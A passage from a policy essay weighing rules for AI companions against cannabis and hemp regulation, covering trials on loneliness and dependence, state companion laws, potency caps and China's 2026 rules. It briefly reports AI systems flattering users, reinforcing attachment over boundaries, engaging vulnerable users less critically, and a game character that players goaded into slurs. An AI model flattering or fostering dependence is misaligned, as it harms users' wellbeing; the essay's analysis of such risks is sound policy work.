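The follow-up is the best evidence against the idea that companions are unusually habit-forming. Of the 65 Replika users who replied four weeks after the trial, 14 had carried on using it after the trial ended, and only six were still using it. By comparison, 40 of 65 word-game players had carried on playing. But the participants were not looking for a companion when they were recruited, and dependence may affect only a few people. If one new user in 20 became dependent, the Replika group of 78 would contain about four dependent users, too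 few for a trial of this size to detect. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary of a five-week trial of 149 people by Chandra and colleagues, people who talked to a chatbot about their feelings became more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for 14 days and half for one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 websites. The 14-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change. Two weeks after they could use AI again, those who answered a further survey were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

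The details suggest that this result does not support premise 4, although it appears to. About 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. People who used it for more hours a day did not benefit more from stopping, though people who had held an account for longer did. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. If that explains the result, the harm comes from ordinary use that replaces small contacts with other people, and rules for AI companions would not address it.

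The deactivation trial also has weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up, and 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the 14-day group. The trial included only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who would have struggled most to stop.

None of these trials can rule out rare, severe harm, such as the deaths of minors that have led to lawsuits. Nor can Kirk and colleagues' larger trial, in which relationship-seeking AI increased attachment but did not change wellbeing. A trial would need many thousands of people, or participants who were already heavy users, to measure such harm.

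### Signs of addiction on Reddit

Heavy users are easier to find in online communities. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They used a language model to pick out 8,207 exchanges between a person and a companion, assign each companion a role, and check for signs of addiction. The roles included friend (36 percent of exchanges), romantic partner (31 percent) and coach (13 percent).

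The signs came from a model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who holds that behavioural addictions share six components. The activity dominates a person's life (salience), changes their mood, and takes up more and more of their time (tolerance). Stopping causes distress (withdrawal), the activity conflicts with relationships or work, and the person relapses after trying to quit.

Mood changes were the most common sign in every role, appearing in 38 percent of exchanges with AI romantic partners. Conflict with the rest of the user's life was most common with AI coaches, at 25 percent, followed by guardians at 19 percent and friends at 17 percent. If that result is right, using a companion for a practical purpose does not protect people from harm, and a rule covering only romantic companions would miss much of the problem.

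The result is uncertain, though, because the method counts many things as signs of addiction that are not. In one example, a user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and ended up "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". The model recorded two signs, mood change and salience, but someone with a new boyfriend could have written the same post. Music and exercise also change people's moods, so mood change is weak evidence of dependence without other signs.

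The percentages also describe exchanges, not people, so they don't measure how many users are addicted. About 62 percent of the posts came from the Replika community, and the team took only popular posts from the Character.AI community. People with dramatic stories are more likely to post, and other users are more likely to upvote their posts. When human annotators checked a sample of 40 exchanges, the model's accuracy on signs of addiction was 80 percent. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their data over-represent extreme experiences, and that they inferred the signs from posts without diagnosing anyone. The posts are useful for showing what dependence might look like. They also contained slightly more reported benefits (11,245) than harms (10,852).

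### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best experimental evidence of benefit. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness before and after on a scale up to 100.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
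| Talking to a chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a human did, but the human was a stranger chatting by text. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, who had failed a comprehension check. They report similar results with those people included.

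A second experiment lasted a week. Of the people who completed it, 314 talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day and 362 only rated their loneliness. Each conversation reduced loneliness by about six points on average, and afterwards the chatbot users were about five points less lonely than the other group. They must therefore have started each session about as lonely as people who had not talked to a chatbot. The gap between the groups also did not widen during the week. The relief seems to have worn off within a day.

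In a third experiment, 1,381 people used one of three chatbots built on the same model: a caring companion, a formal assistant, or a limited program that could only do sums, unit conversions and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and by 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the limited program. The difference came mainly from how heard people felt, which they rated at 71 out of 100 for the companion and 25 for the assistant. A warm manner therefore produces much of the benefit, but a similar manner also increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Regulation that made companions colder would probably reduce both the attachment and the relief from loneliness.

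Users' own accounts are more favourable than the trials, as one would expect from people who chose the product and kept using it. De Freitas and colleagues analysed reviews of Replika and found that 89 percent of those mentioning loneliness were positive, compared with 64 percent of the others. People the app had not helped may have deleted it without writing a review.

Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, polled companion users in June. Some found their exchanges with AI more comfortable than those with people, and many said they would feel a personal loss if it disappeared. More than a third said their companion agreed with them too much, and a majority expected AI to deepen isolation and loneliness in the years ahead. Users are therefore enthusiastic with some awareness of the risks, though people often think a product is dangerous for society but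 not for themselves.

### What people would otherwise do

These studies reach different conclusions partly because they compare chatbots with different things, so all of their results could be true. Talking to a chatbot relieved loneliness more than sitting alone, no more than playing word games over three weeks, and slightly less than going two weeks without AI.

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot has no fixed effect, because its effect is the difference between what happens to its users and what would have happened to them without it (the counterfactual). For example, people with clinical symptoms improved more over four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, than people on a waiting list did. But waiting for treatment may make people worse, so the trial probably overstated the benefit for anyone who could have seen a therapist. The waiting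 list may have been the right comparison for someone who would have waited months.

This argument weakens claims of harm that compare a companion with an ideal friendship a lonely person doesn't have. It also weakens claims of benefit that compare it with 15 minutes of silence, since most people would do something else with the time. The alternative can also change. Tappin points out that if nearly everyone used chatbots, the friend someone would have called might be busy talking to one.

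Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define harm as leaving people worse off overall than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose a lonely man would rate his life at 4 out of 10 without a companion, 6 with an engagement-optimised one and 7 with a more responsibly designed one. The engagement-optimised companion helps him compared with having no companion, but harms him compared with having the more responsibly designed one.

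The second comparison is the right one for judging a design rule, even though it seems odd to say that a product harms someone whose life it improves. A rule that changes how companions behave moves the user from a 6 to a 7, whereas a ban moves them from a 6 to a 4. A regulator considering an age limit should ask what young people would do without companions, and one considering a limit on relationship-seeking should ask how a more reserved companion would affect the same users.

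Knox and colleagues also distinguish what people want now from what they want to want. Someone may crave a cigarette and also wish to quit, and a seller who sells them one satisfies only the craving. Loss of control is this kind of conflict, so being content while using a companion doesn't show whether someone depends on it.

### Cannabis as medicine

People who use cannabis for pain or sleep are the closest parallel to people who use AI companions for loneliness. Lapham, Matson and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of Cannabis Use Disorder and Reasons for Use Among Adults*, studied primary care patients in Washington State who used cannabis. Cannabis use disorder was as common among patients who used the drug only for medical reasons as among the others, but moderate and severe cases were more common among those who used it for non-medical reasons, whether or not they also used it medically.

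One explanation is that someone who takes cannabis every night for pain can easily develop tolerance and withdrawal, two symptoms that are enough for a mild diagnosis if they cause real distress. That person is somewhat dependent but may still be better off. But the study looked at a single point in time and relied on people's own accounts of why they used cannabis, and people whose use is causing trouble may be less likely to call it medicine.

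Relief can also be misleading evidence of benefit. Cannabis withdrawal often causes anxiety and poor sleep, so someone who uses cannabis for either may partly be treating withdrawal after a day without it. De Freitas and colleagues' participants were new to their chatbot, so withdrawal can't explain why it made them feel better. But a person who has talked to the same companion every night for two years may feel lonely without it partly because they are used to it, though no trial has tested this.

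Patients in medical cannabis programmes usually need a doctor's approval, which gives the doctor a chance to notice a problem. Nobody has that role when a person uses an AI companion to cope with grief.

### A contented widower and a student who cannot stop

A retired widower with few friends might talk to a companion for three hours a day. He enjoys it, has never tried to stop and sleeps well. He is a heavy user, but he shows no loss of control and, on this description, no use despite harm. He would be upset if the service closed, but distress at a loss is not a disorder, and people also grieve when a friend moves away.

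Whether the companion harms him depends on how he would otherwise spend the three hours. If he would watch television alone, it probably does him some good. If he used to play cards with neighbours on Tuesdays and has stopped going, he has given up an activity for it, which is one of the 11 symptoms of cannabis use disorder. His contentment might hide that loss. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier paper by the Stanford researchers who followed Character.AI users, found that companions may reinforce loneliness in people with small social networks, according to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). That is a reason to check on him, but like the other surveys, it can't show that the companion caused the loneliness.

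Suppose a student talks to a companion for an hour a day, usually after midnight. She has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it each time, and she is failing a morning class because she oversleeps. She uses it for half as long as the average Character.AI user, but she has repeatedly failed to cut down and keeps using it despite harm. She would meet the threshold for a disorder by the standards psychiatrists apply to cannabis. Her case is clearer than his because she wants to stop and can't, however she would otherwise spend the hour.

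Premise 4 is true of the student but may not be true of the widower. A company that flagged accounts by hours of use would flag him but not her. Its logs would contain better evidence, such as her four deletions, how late at night she used the companion, and perhaps messages telling it that she wanted to quit.

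## Which products the rules cover

The student who keeps reinstalling her companion might be using Replika or the general assistant that helps with her coursework. A law can help her only if it covers the chatbot she uses, so Premise 5, that rules can reduce harm without a ban, depends on how legislators define the products they regulate. Congress got this wrong in 2018, when its definition of legal hemp let companies sell intoxicating THC products outside the rules for cannabis shops.

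### Legal hemp that intoxicates

Hemp and marijuana belong to the same species, and from 1970 to 2018 federal law generally treated both as marijuana. The 2018 Farm Bill removed hemp from that category. It defined hemp as cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC (the main form of THC) by dry weight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026). The definition also covered extracts and other derivatives of the plant.

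The limit works well enough for the plant itself. A gram of hemp flower at 0.3 percent contains 3 milligrams of THC, while a gram of flower from an Ontario shop usually contains at least 200. Shawn Hauser, a lawyer who specialises in hemp, told Cannabis Business Times that the definition was meant for crops on farms, not finished products.

The legal maximum for THC is 0.3% of a product's dry weight, so adding sugar or flour increases the amount of THC a manufacturer may include.

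| Product | Weight | Most delta-9 THC allowed at 0.3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Hemp flower | 1 g | 3 mg |
| Small gummy | 5 g | 15 mg |
| Large gummy | 10 g | 30 mg |
| Brownie | 100 g | 300 mg |

Licensed shops in California and Colorado may sell edibles with at most 10 milligrams of THC per serving. The figures for gummies and brownies are slightly too high, because the law counts dry weight and both contain some water.

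The legality of drinks depends heavily on that detail. In *How are THC gummies and seltzers legal?*, the manufacturer Cornbread Hemp defends its 5-milligram seltzer by counting the weight of the whole 12-ounce can, about 355 grams. But the cannabis website Leafly points out that a drink has virtually no dry weight. Once the water is excluded, a drink with 5 milligrams of THC needs about 1.7 grams of dissolved solids to stay within the limit. An unsweetened seltzer might not contain that much, while a drink with 30 grams of sugar could legally hold 90 milligrams of THC.

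For *Potency and safety analysis of hemp delta-9 products*, Johnson, Malone and colleagues (2023) bought 53 products online and had a laboratory test them. All but two were within the federal limit on THC by weight. The products averaged 10 milligrams of THC per serving, the most a licensed shop in California could sell, and one contained 37. But THC made up only 0.154 percent of their weight on average, so manufacturers could have nearly doubled the dose without breaking federal law. Sellers checked the buyer's age at checkout for only 15 percent of the products. The researchers had excluded companies with poor customer ratings, so the rest of the market was probably no more careful.

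The 2018 definition also limited only delta-9 THC. Manufacturers can convert cannabidiol (CBD), a non-intoxicating hemp compound, into delta-8 THC, which is similar but somewhat weaker. Some hemp flower is rich in tetrahydrocannabinolic acid (THCA), which turns into THC when someone lights the flower.

Products that counted as hemp avoided the limits on strength and other rules too. *Legal Tetrahydrocannabinol in the US* (Nippler, Pearson and Friedman, 2026) counts 24 states that allowed intoxicating hemp products in October 2025. Ten of those states had no age restriction on them, and 14 did not regulate their advertising. By October 2026 the industry was worth $28 billion, according to ABC News' *$28B hemp THC industry fights to save itself from looming federal ban* (2026).

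### The correction

Congress rewrote the definition of hemp in November 2025. The 0.3 percent limit now applies to total THC, including THCA. A finished product may contain at most 0.4 milligrams of THC and other cannabinoids with similar effects per container, meaning the innermost packaging that touches the product. Cannabinoids made outside the plant, such as converted delta-8, no longer count as hemp.

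A limit in milligrams stays the same however much the product weighs. One 5-milligram gummy contains 12.5 times the new limit of 0.4 milligrams per container, and a bag of ten contains 125 times the limit. A company could wrap each gummy separately so that each counts as its own container, but each could still contain at most 0.4 milligrams, so a customer would have to eat 13 to get 5 milligrams.

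The cap is so low that it also affects products people do not buy for intoxication. Some CBD oils contain traces of THC totalling more than 0.4 milligrams a bottle. Jonathan Miller of the U.S. Hemp Roundtable, an industry group, says the law will eliminate 95 percent of hemp cannabinoid products, more than $30 billion in revenue and over 200,000 jobs (Reed, 2026, *THC ban takes effect in days*). Miller has an interest in a high estimate, and his revenue figure is larger than the value ABC News gives for the whole industry. His group says it would accept age restrictions, accurate labels and some limit on THC.

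The new definition was due to take effect on November 12, 2026. On September 1 the House approved a temporary funding law with a clause that postponed most of the definition until December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). Only the exclusion of cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce naturally took effect on time (cannabusiness.law, *NEWS FLASH*, 2026). On December 3, Reed reported that the rest was still due to take effect on December 11.

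The temporary funding law expires on the same day, so its replacement could include another delay. Two Republican senators have said they will not support a funding bill that reverses the ban (Angell, 2026, *GOP Senators Say They'll Try To Block Any Government Funding Bill*). The Hemp Guardrails Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on November 17, would raise the THC threshold to 1 percent and add a minimum age of 21, mandatory testing and a ban on smokable hemp flower. If that threshold applied to finished products without a limit per serving, a 10-gram gummy could contain 100 milligrams of THC.

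Even if the correction takes effect on time, affected products may stay on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Change to Federal Definition of Hemp and Implications for Federal Enforcement* (2025) warns that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Drug Enforcement Administration may lack the resources to enforce it broadly. Congress also told the FDA to publish lists of the cannabinoids concerned within 90 days. The agency had not done so by August 2026, so companies had no official list of the compounds "with similar effects" that count towards the cap.

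Nippler and colleagues describe how vaping companies similarly escaped federal tobacco regulation for years, until the FDA extended its authority to all tobacco products. Some companies then switched to synthetic nicotine, which is not derived from tobacco, so Congress had to amend the definition of a tobacco product in 2022. Alcohol law avoided this problem because it regulates drinks by their ethanol content, whatever the producer ferments. Nippler and colleagues want cannabis law to work the same way, with limits on the total intoxicating content of the final product.

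### Twelve companion laws

Twelve states had passed AI companion laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to sources of help. Ten also add protections for minors.

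A legislature can define a companion by its marketing, its purpose or its capabilities. Several states have used marketing to define a related group of products, mental health chatbots. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight laws, including those of Nevada, Utah and Illinois, that cover only chatbots designed for mental health care or presented as able to provide it. A marketing definition makes coverage easy to establish, because a regulator can read the advertisements. But a company can take its product out of the "presented as" category by changing its claims, while users keep confiding in the same chatbot.

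A definition by purpose classifies a chatbot by what the company built it to do. It would cover Replika but not general assistants. In the British trial of steering vectors, the people who had turned to AI for company had mostly used general assistants. The definition would also give companies a reason to describe a companion as a coach or a study partner, much as the Farm Bill gave companies a reason to make THC products from hemp.

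The comparison with hemp is imperfect. Hemp manufacturers deliberately made intoxicating products to fit the legal definition of hemp, whereas OpenAI did not add companionship to ChatGPT to avoid companion laws. General assistants were widespread before any state passed such a law, and some users turned to them for company on their own initiative. This gap would therefore exist even if every company acted in good faith.

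The twelve companion laws define the products they cover mostly by capability. Most cover chatbots that have humanlike features and sustain relationships over multiple interactions. Tobey and colleagues list five states, including Connecticut, whose broader wording covers any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. However, the Connecticut definition quoted in *AI Companion Legislation in the United States* (Irvin, Bhargava and Knox, 2026) also requires that the chatbot be able to sustain a relationship, which puts it closer to the first group.

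Nearly every modern chatbot simulates conversation, so without exemptions the broader definitions would cover almost all of them. Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions. A bank's customer service chatbot should therefore fall outside most of these laws, even if it is friendly and remembers the customer's last complaint. General assistants do not fit such exemptions easily, because people use them for almost everything. The same model might be exempt when an employer provides it for work and covered when an employee opens it on her own phone.

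A definition by capability can also leave gaps if it names the wrong capability. A law that covered only chatbots with memory between conversations would miss a companion that forgets each conversation but keeps someone talking for three hours a night. In the British trial, memory did not make the AI more likeable or engaging, so a company might lose little by removing it. The company would then have a product that was as habit-forming as before but no longer covered by the law, like the manufacturers who switched from delta-9 to delta-8 THC.

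### Four products under two laws

Connecticut and Nebraska show how much the wording matters. Connecticut's law covers AI with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It excludes a game chatbot only if the chatbot is a feature of the game, replies only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or unrelated topics. Nebraska is one of the states with the broader wording about simulating conversation, and Irvin and colleagues note that its law has no exemption for games.

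Neither law takes effect until 2027, so no court has applied these definitions. The table gives the most natural reading of them.

| Product | Connecticut | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Covered | Covered |
| ChatGPT with memory | Probably covered | Covered |
| Game character that converses freely | Covered, unless it cannot leave the subject of the game | Covered |
| Open-weight model run at home | May fit the definition, but probably nobody has duties | Probably nobody has duties |

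Replika is the easy case because it talks in a humanlike way and maintains a relationship for months. Irvin and colleagues name it as one of the products legislators had in mind.

ChatGPT clearly simulates conversation, so Nebraska's wording covers it unless an exemption applies. In Connecticut the dispute would be over the word "relationship". OpenAI could argue that remembering someone's dietary requirements is no more a relationship than a pharmacist's record of prescriptions. But the law's definition is based on what the AI is able to do, and ChatGPT can discuss a man's divorce with him every night and remember what he said. The definition therefore probably covers ChatGPT, even though most people never use it that way. Turning memory off might not change this, because a user can reopen and continue an old conversation.

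A blacksmith in a fantasy game might speak through a language model and remember each player. Connecticut's definition would not cover an older blacksmith who only recited prewritten lines, because his responses would not be adaptive. The new blacksmith could qualify for the exclusion if he talked only about the game. But if a player told him that her father had died, and he comforted her and asked how she was sleeping, he would no longer qualify, because he would have discussed something outside the game and perhaps her mental health.

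Irvin and colleagues emphasise that the excluded chatbot must be unable to discuss these subjects, which suggests that game companies need technical barriers as well as a policy. They cite a Darth Vader character in the game *Fortnite*, which used outside AI models to talk to players. Soon after its launch, players got it to swear and use racial slurs. Irvin and colleagues worry that the exclusion could discourage studios, especially small ones, from making such characters. All three are lawyers at Reed Smith, and one co-chairs its video games group, so they are likely to be alert to costs for game companies, but the difficulty they describe is real. Nebraska avoids having to decide what counts as talk about the game, but its rules therefore cover even a blacksmith character who discusses only swords.

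Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. On a home computer, with a program that saves past conversations, such a model could meet Connecticut's definition as fully as Replika does. However, Connecticut's duties fall on operators, and it is unclear who the operator would be. The company that published the model cannot see the conversations or intervene in a crisis. The person running the model could do both, but requiring her to refer herself to a crisis line would be pointless. The sensible reading is that nobody has duties, although neither definition settles the matter.

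This last gap is the least troubling, because when someone runs a model at home, no company is trying to keep her talking. The widower and the student could still come to depend on such a model, but there would be no seller to regulate.

Whether the rules cover a product should not depend on where its model runs, though. Irvin and colleagues describe inZOI, a life simulation game from the South Korean company Krafton, whose characters have lasting memory and unscripted dialogue from language models on the player's own device. A company selling AI companions could also run its models on users' devices and charge for the app. A law that covered only chatbots running on company servers would exempt that company, even though it would have strong reasons to encourage heavy use.

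### Matching the definition to the duty

How broad a definition should be depends on what the law requires of the products it covers. Telling users that they are talking to an AI is easy, and a person in crisis may confide in any chatbot, so there is a good case for applying disclosure and crisis-response duties to nearly all chatbots. Mistakenly covering a video game character does little harm if the game only has to display a notice. It does more harm if the law requires the character to be less friendly or the developer to verify every player's age. The new hemp law combines a broad definition with a limit that few existing products can meet, so it threatens CBD oils as well as the gummies that Congress set out to remove.

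A stricter duty could depend on how people use a product, so that a general assistant's provider would identify the accounts used mainly for companionship and apply the duty to those. This approach comes closest to what makes something an AI companion, and it would cover the student whichever product she chose. It would not affect the millions of people who use the same assistant for spreadsheets.

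Sorting accounts by use would raise privacy concerns, because companies would have to analyse intimate conversations. All twelve laws already require companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, which generally means analysing conversations by machine, but sorting accounts would extend that analysis. A law could forbid companies to use the results for advertising. Companies would also have an incentive to classify as few accounts as possible, so regulators would need to check a sample of their decisions, with users' names removed.

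## Limits on strength and on time

A law can limit how strong a product is or how much of it people use. For cannabis, a potency cap limits strength by setting a legal maximum for THC. According to Premise 5, rules like this can reduce harm without a ban, but hardly anyone has measured whether potency caps do. AI companions have nothing as simple as THC to cap, but New York, California and China already require reminders during long conversations. China also forbids companies from making dependence their goal.

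### Potency caps and THC taxes

A percentage cap limits THC as a share of a product's weight and usually applies to flower and concentrates. Governments usually limit edibles by milligrams of THC per serving or package. The table shows the rules for recreational cannabis in six places. Most of it comes from Graham, Assefa and colleagues (2026), *International Policy Approaches for Higher THC Cannabis Products*, and the Connecticut row also reflects a change reported in MJBizDaily's *Connecticut lawmakers reimpose THC cap on cannabis flower* (2026).

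| Place | Flower | Concentrates | Edibles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 30% | 60% | 5 mg per serving |
| Connecticut | 35% | No cap since 2026 (previously 70%) | 5 mg per serving |
| Quebec | 30% | 30% | 10 mg per package |
| Uruguay | No legal cap, but pharmacies sell 20% | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Germany | 10% for buyers aged 18 to 20 | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Netherlands | No cap; average 13.8% | No cap; hashish averages 26.3% | No cap |

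The caps on flower restrict very little, because the cannabis plant can't produce much more than 30 to 35 percent THC. In Ontario, which has no such cap, the average flower listing had a maximum of 29.4 percent THC in 2024, so most flower sold there would be legal in Vermont. Vermont's 60 percent cap on concentrates is more restrictive, and would exclude the average shatter, resin and vaporiser cartridge on sale in Ontario.

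Connecticut's legislators voted in April 2026 to remove the THC cap on flower, then restored it within weeks, after senators from both parties objected. They did remove the cap on concentrates, which matters more. In Vermont, the cannabis regulators want to remove the cap on concentrates and the health department wants to keep it, according to Ganjapreneur's *Vermont Department of Health Opposes Removal of THC Potency Cap*. Washington State never passed a cap. Lauren Davis, a legislator who proposed several, told News From The States that the industry had managed to "crush every bill that I've ever attempted in this area". The one proposal that became law, in 2024, requires shops to warn customers that high-potency products are associated with psychotic disorders.

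A government can also tax THC. Illinois's 2019 legalisation law set a tax of 10 percent of the price for cannabis with up to 35 percent THC and 25 percent for anything stronger. Canada charges a duty of one cent per milligram of THC on edibles and extracts. A tax per milligram is harder to get around than a cap, because someone who uses more to make up for weaker cannabis pays tax on the extra.

Such a tax also falls mainly on heavy users. Suppose a government charged one cent per milligram of THC on flower with 20 percent THC. Someone who smoked 1.5 grams a day would pay $90 a month, and someone who smoked 0.3 grams on three days a month would pay $1.80. Heavy users have a strong reason to cut down, but those who can't pay the most, and many heavy users are not well off. New York tried a tax per milligram and replaced it in 2024 with a flat percentage of the wholesale price, after complaints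 that it was costly and hard to administer.

### The case for caps and the case against

Graham and colleagues searched six research databases and government websites for policies on strong cannabis. They describe studies of education and warning labels, but none that measured whether a potency cap reduced use or harm. Such a study would be difficult because few places have caps, and Vermont, Connecticut and Montana exempt medical patients from theirs. Quebec comes closest to a test, but it also has fewer shops and a public monopoly, so nobody can isolate the effect of its cap.

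The case for caps therefore rests on indirect evidence that strength rises where companies may sell products of any strength. In Colorado, the average THC content of legal flower rose from 14 to 19 percent between 2014 and 2020, and that of concentrates from 46 to 68 percent. Australia has no THC cap on medical cannabis, and doctors there can prescribe products with at least 88 percent THC. Illegal Australian cannabis averages about 12 percent THC and has become only about 1 percent stronger in a decade. Something about legal selling, and not just better growing, seems to push strength up.

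Opponents reply that people will use more of a weaker product. Graham and colleagues accept that a cap can't prevent this. But if people only partly cut back when cannabis gets stronger, they probably only partly compensate when it gets weaker. The Dutch smokers' doses rose roughly with the square root of strength. If that also held for vaporisers, a 60 percent cap on a cartridge with 82 percent THC would cut the user's dose by about 14 percent, but the user would inhale about 17 percent more vapour. The benefit would be modest and would come with some harm to the lungs, and this estimate rests on one small study of people smoking flower.

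The other objection is that buyers will turn to illegal sellers, whose products may be contaminated. Making extracts at home can also cause fires and explosions. The objection is serious for a tight cap, such as Canada's limit on edibles, which seems to send some buyers to illegal sellers. It is weaker against a 60 percent cap, which still allows a very strong legal product. Graham and colleagues suggest announcing a cap well in advance, so that people can reduce their doses gradually and avoid withdrawal.

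Serving limits protect people who don't know how strong a product is. Colorado limited edibles to 10 milligrams of THC per serving and 100 per package after people ate too much, including some who had not meant to take cannabis at all. The limits do little for people who know the strength and can't stop, since anyone who wants 50 milligrams can eat five servings. Few people use an AI companion by accident, so rules for companions need to help people who can't stop.

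### China's rules

China has tried more of these ideas on AI companions than any other country. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on December 27, 2025. It issued the final rules with four other agencies in April 2026, and they took effect on July 15. The table compares the translation of the draft in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* with the translation of the final text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

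| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Humanlike AI that interacts emotionally with users | The same, if the emotional interaction is continuing |
| Long sessions | After two hours, remind the user to stop for a while | Every two hours, remind the user to watch the time |
| Training on conversations | Only with the user's separate consent | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
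| Users who want to leave | Companion services must stop when asked | All covered services must stop when asked |
| Users at risk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The company intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Fines | None specified | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

Most of the changes to the draft made the rules easier to comply with. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) had predicted that the consent rule would be softened, because almost all Chinese AI companies train on users' conversations. But the final text added a ban on flattering users so excessively that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. The ban would apply to something like OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update if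 it had that effect.

The fines are trivial for large companies, but regulators can also order a company to stop offering a service, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it. A company needs an assessment when it launches a service or when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment report must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that dependence is not scored separately. It may show up only indirectly, in the figures on length of use.

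The hardest question is which conversations count as continuing emotional interaction. The final text excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve such interaction. For the draft, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, who sits on the committee that writes China's technical standards for cybersecurity, proposed counting any conversation that met two of three criteria: the AI actively recognises emotions, what it recognises affects its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style. Companies could exploit this test. A language model can respond to sadness without a separate component for recognising emotions, so a company could argue that its model met only the third criterion, however warm its replies.

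China's largest companies closed the services that let users create their own AI characters rather than risk breaking the new rules. ByteDance's Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users in March, and Alibaba's Qwen, which had about 166 million, gave about ten days' notice. Tencent had already closed the version in its assistant, Yuanbao, on June 30. Some users had modelled characters on dead relatives or had talked to the same one every day for two years. One user, Li, told Fortune (2026) that "it was like we were forced to be separated by our parents". The Next Web reports that people wanted copies of their conversations and couldn't get them, although the rules require companies to let users copy their chat records.

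The rules did not ban companions for adults. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own companion app, and smaller apps kept running. Users could switch apps, much as some cannabis buyers respond to a cap by going to an illegal seller. The alternative apps are legal, but users may have moved from large companies that regulators watch closely to small ones that have been slower to comply.

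### A ceiling on relationship-seeking

The closest equivalent to a percentage cap would be a ceiling on relationship-seeking. A regulator, or a laboratory working for it, would send each chatbot a standard set of messages and score the replies. Kirk and colleagues did roughly this for 100 models, with 100 messages and GPT-4.1 as the judge. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours and classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. All the models tested, including Claude-4 and o3-mini, reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries. Different companies' models also did well on different sensitive subjects, so a model could meet a ceiling on its average score and still fail seriously on one subject.

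A company could pass the test with one version of its chatbot and give the public another. Most tests use the API, the connection through which other software sends messages to a model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that API scores may not hold for the chatbot people use, even when nobody is cheating. Testing the public version is slower. The researchers limited themselves to 150 messages every three hours. At that rate, INTIMA's prompts would take more than six hours per product. A company's terms of service may also forbid automated testing, though a law on AI companions could override them.

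A chatbot's behaviour also changes with the user and over time. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) studied GPT-4.1, Replika and Character.AI in conversations with vulnerable people. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions, the kind of reply most likely to help people think a problem through. In exploratory comparisons, it also asked fewer of these questions when users reported more depression, anxiety and loneliness. Replika gave more advice to users who had bonded with it. A fixed set of test messages would not detect these differences, so a tester would need to simulate different users and continue each conversation for weeks.

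Even with a reliable test, the regulator would be unsure where to set the limit on affection, since one low enough to reduce attachment would probably also reduce the relief from loneliness. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish real support, such as knowing when to challenge a user, from performed warmth. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom. Requiring a minimum standard of support might do more good than limiting affection, though testers would find it harder to agree on what good support is.

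### Training rewards and product features

Quebec's public shops may sell only cannabis flower with no added THC, though producers elsewhere may add it. Quebec's rule limits how a product becomes strong, and a ban on using engagement as a training reward would similarly limit how a chatbot becomes engaging. Inspectors would check what a company's reward models predict and which metrics it uses to choose between versions of the chatbot. They couldn't learn this by talking to the chatbot, so a law would have to require companies to keep training records and let inspectors see them.

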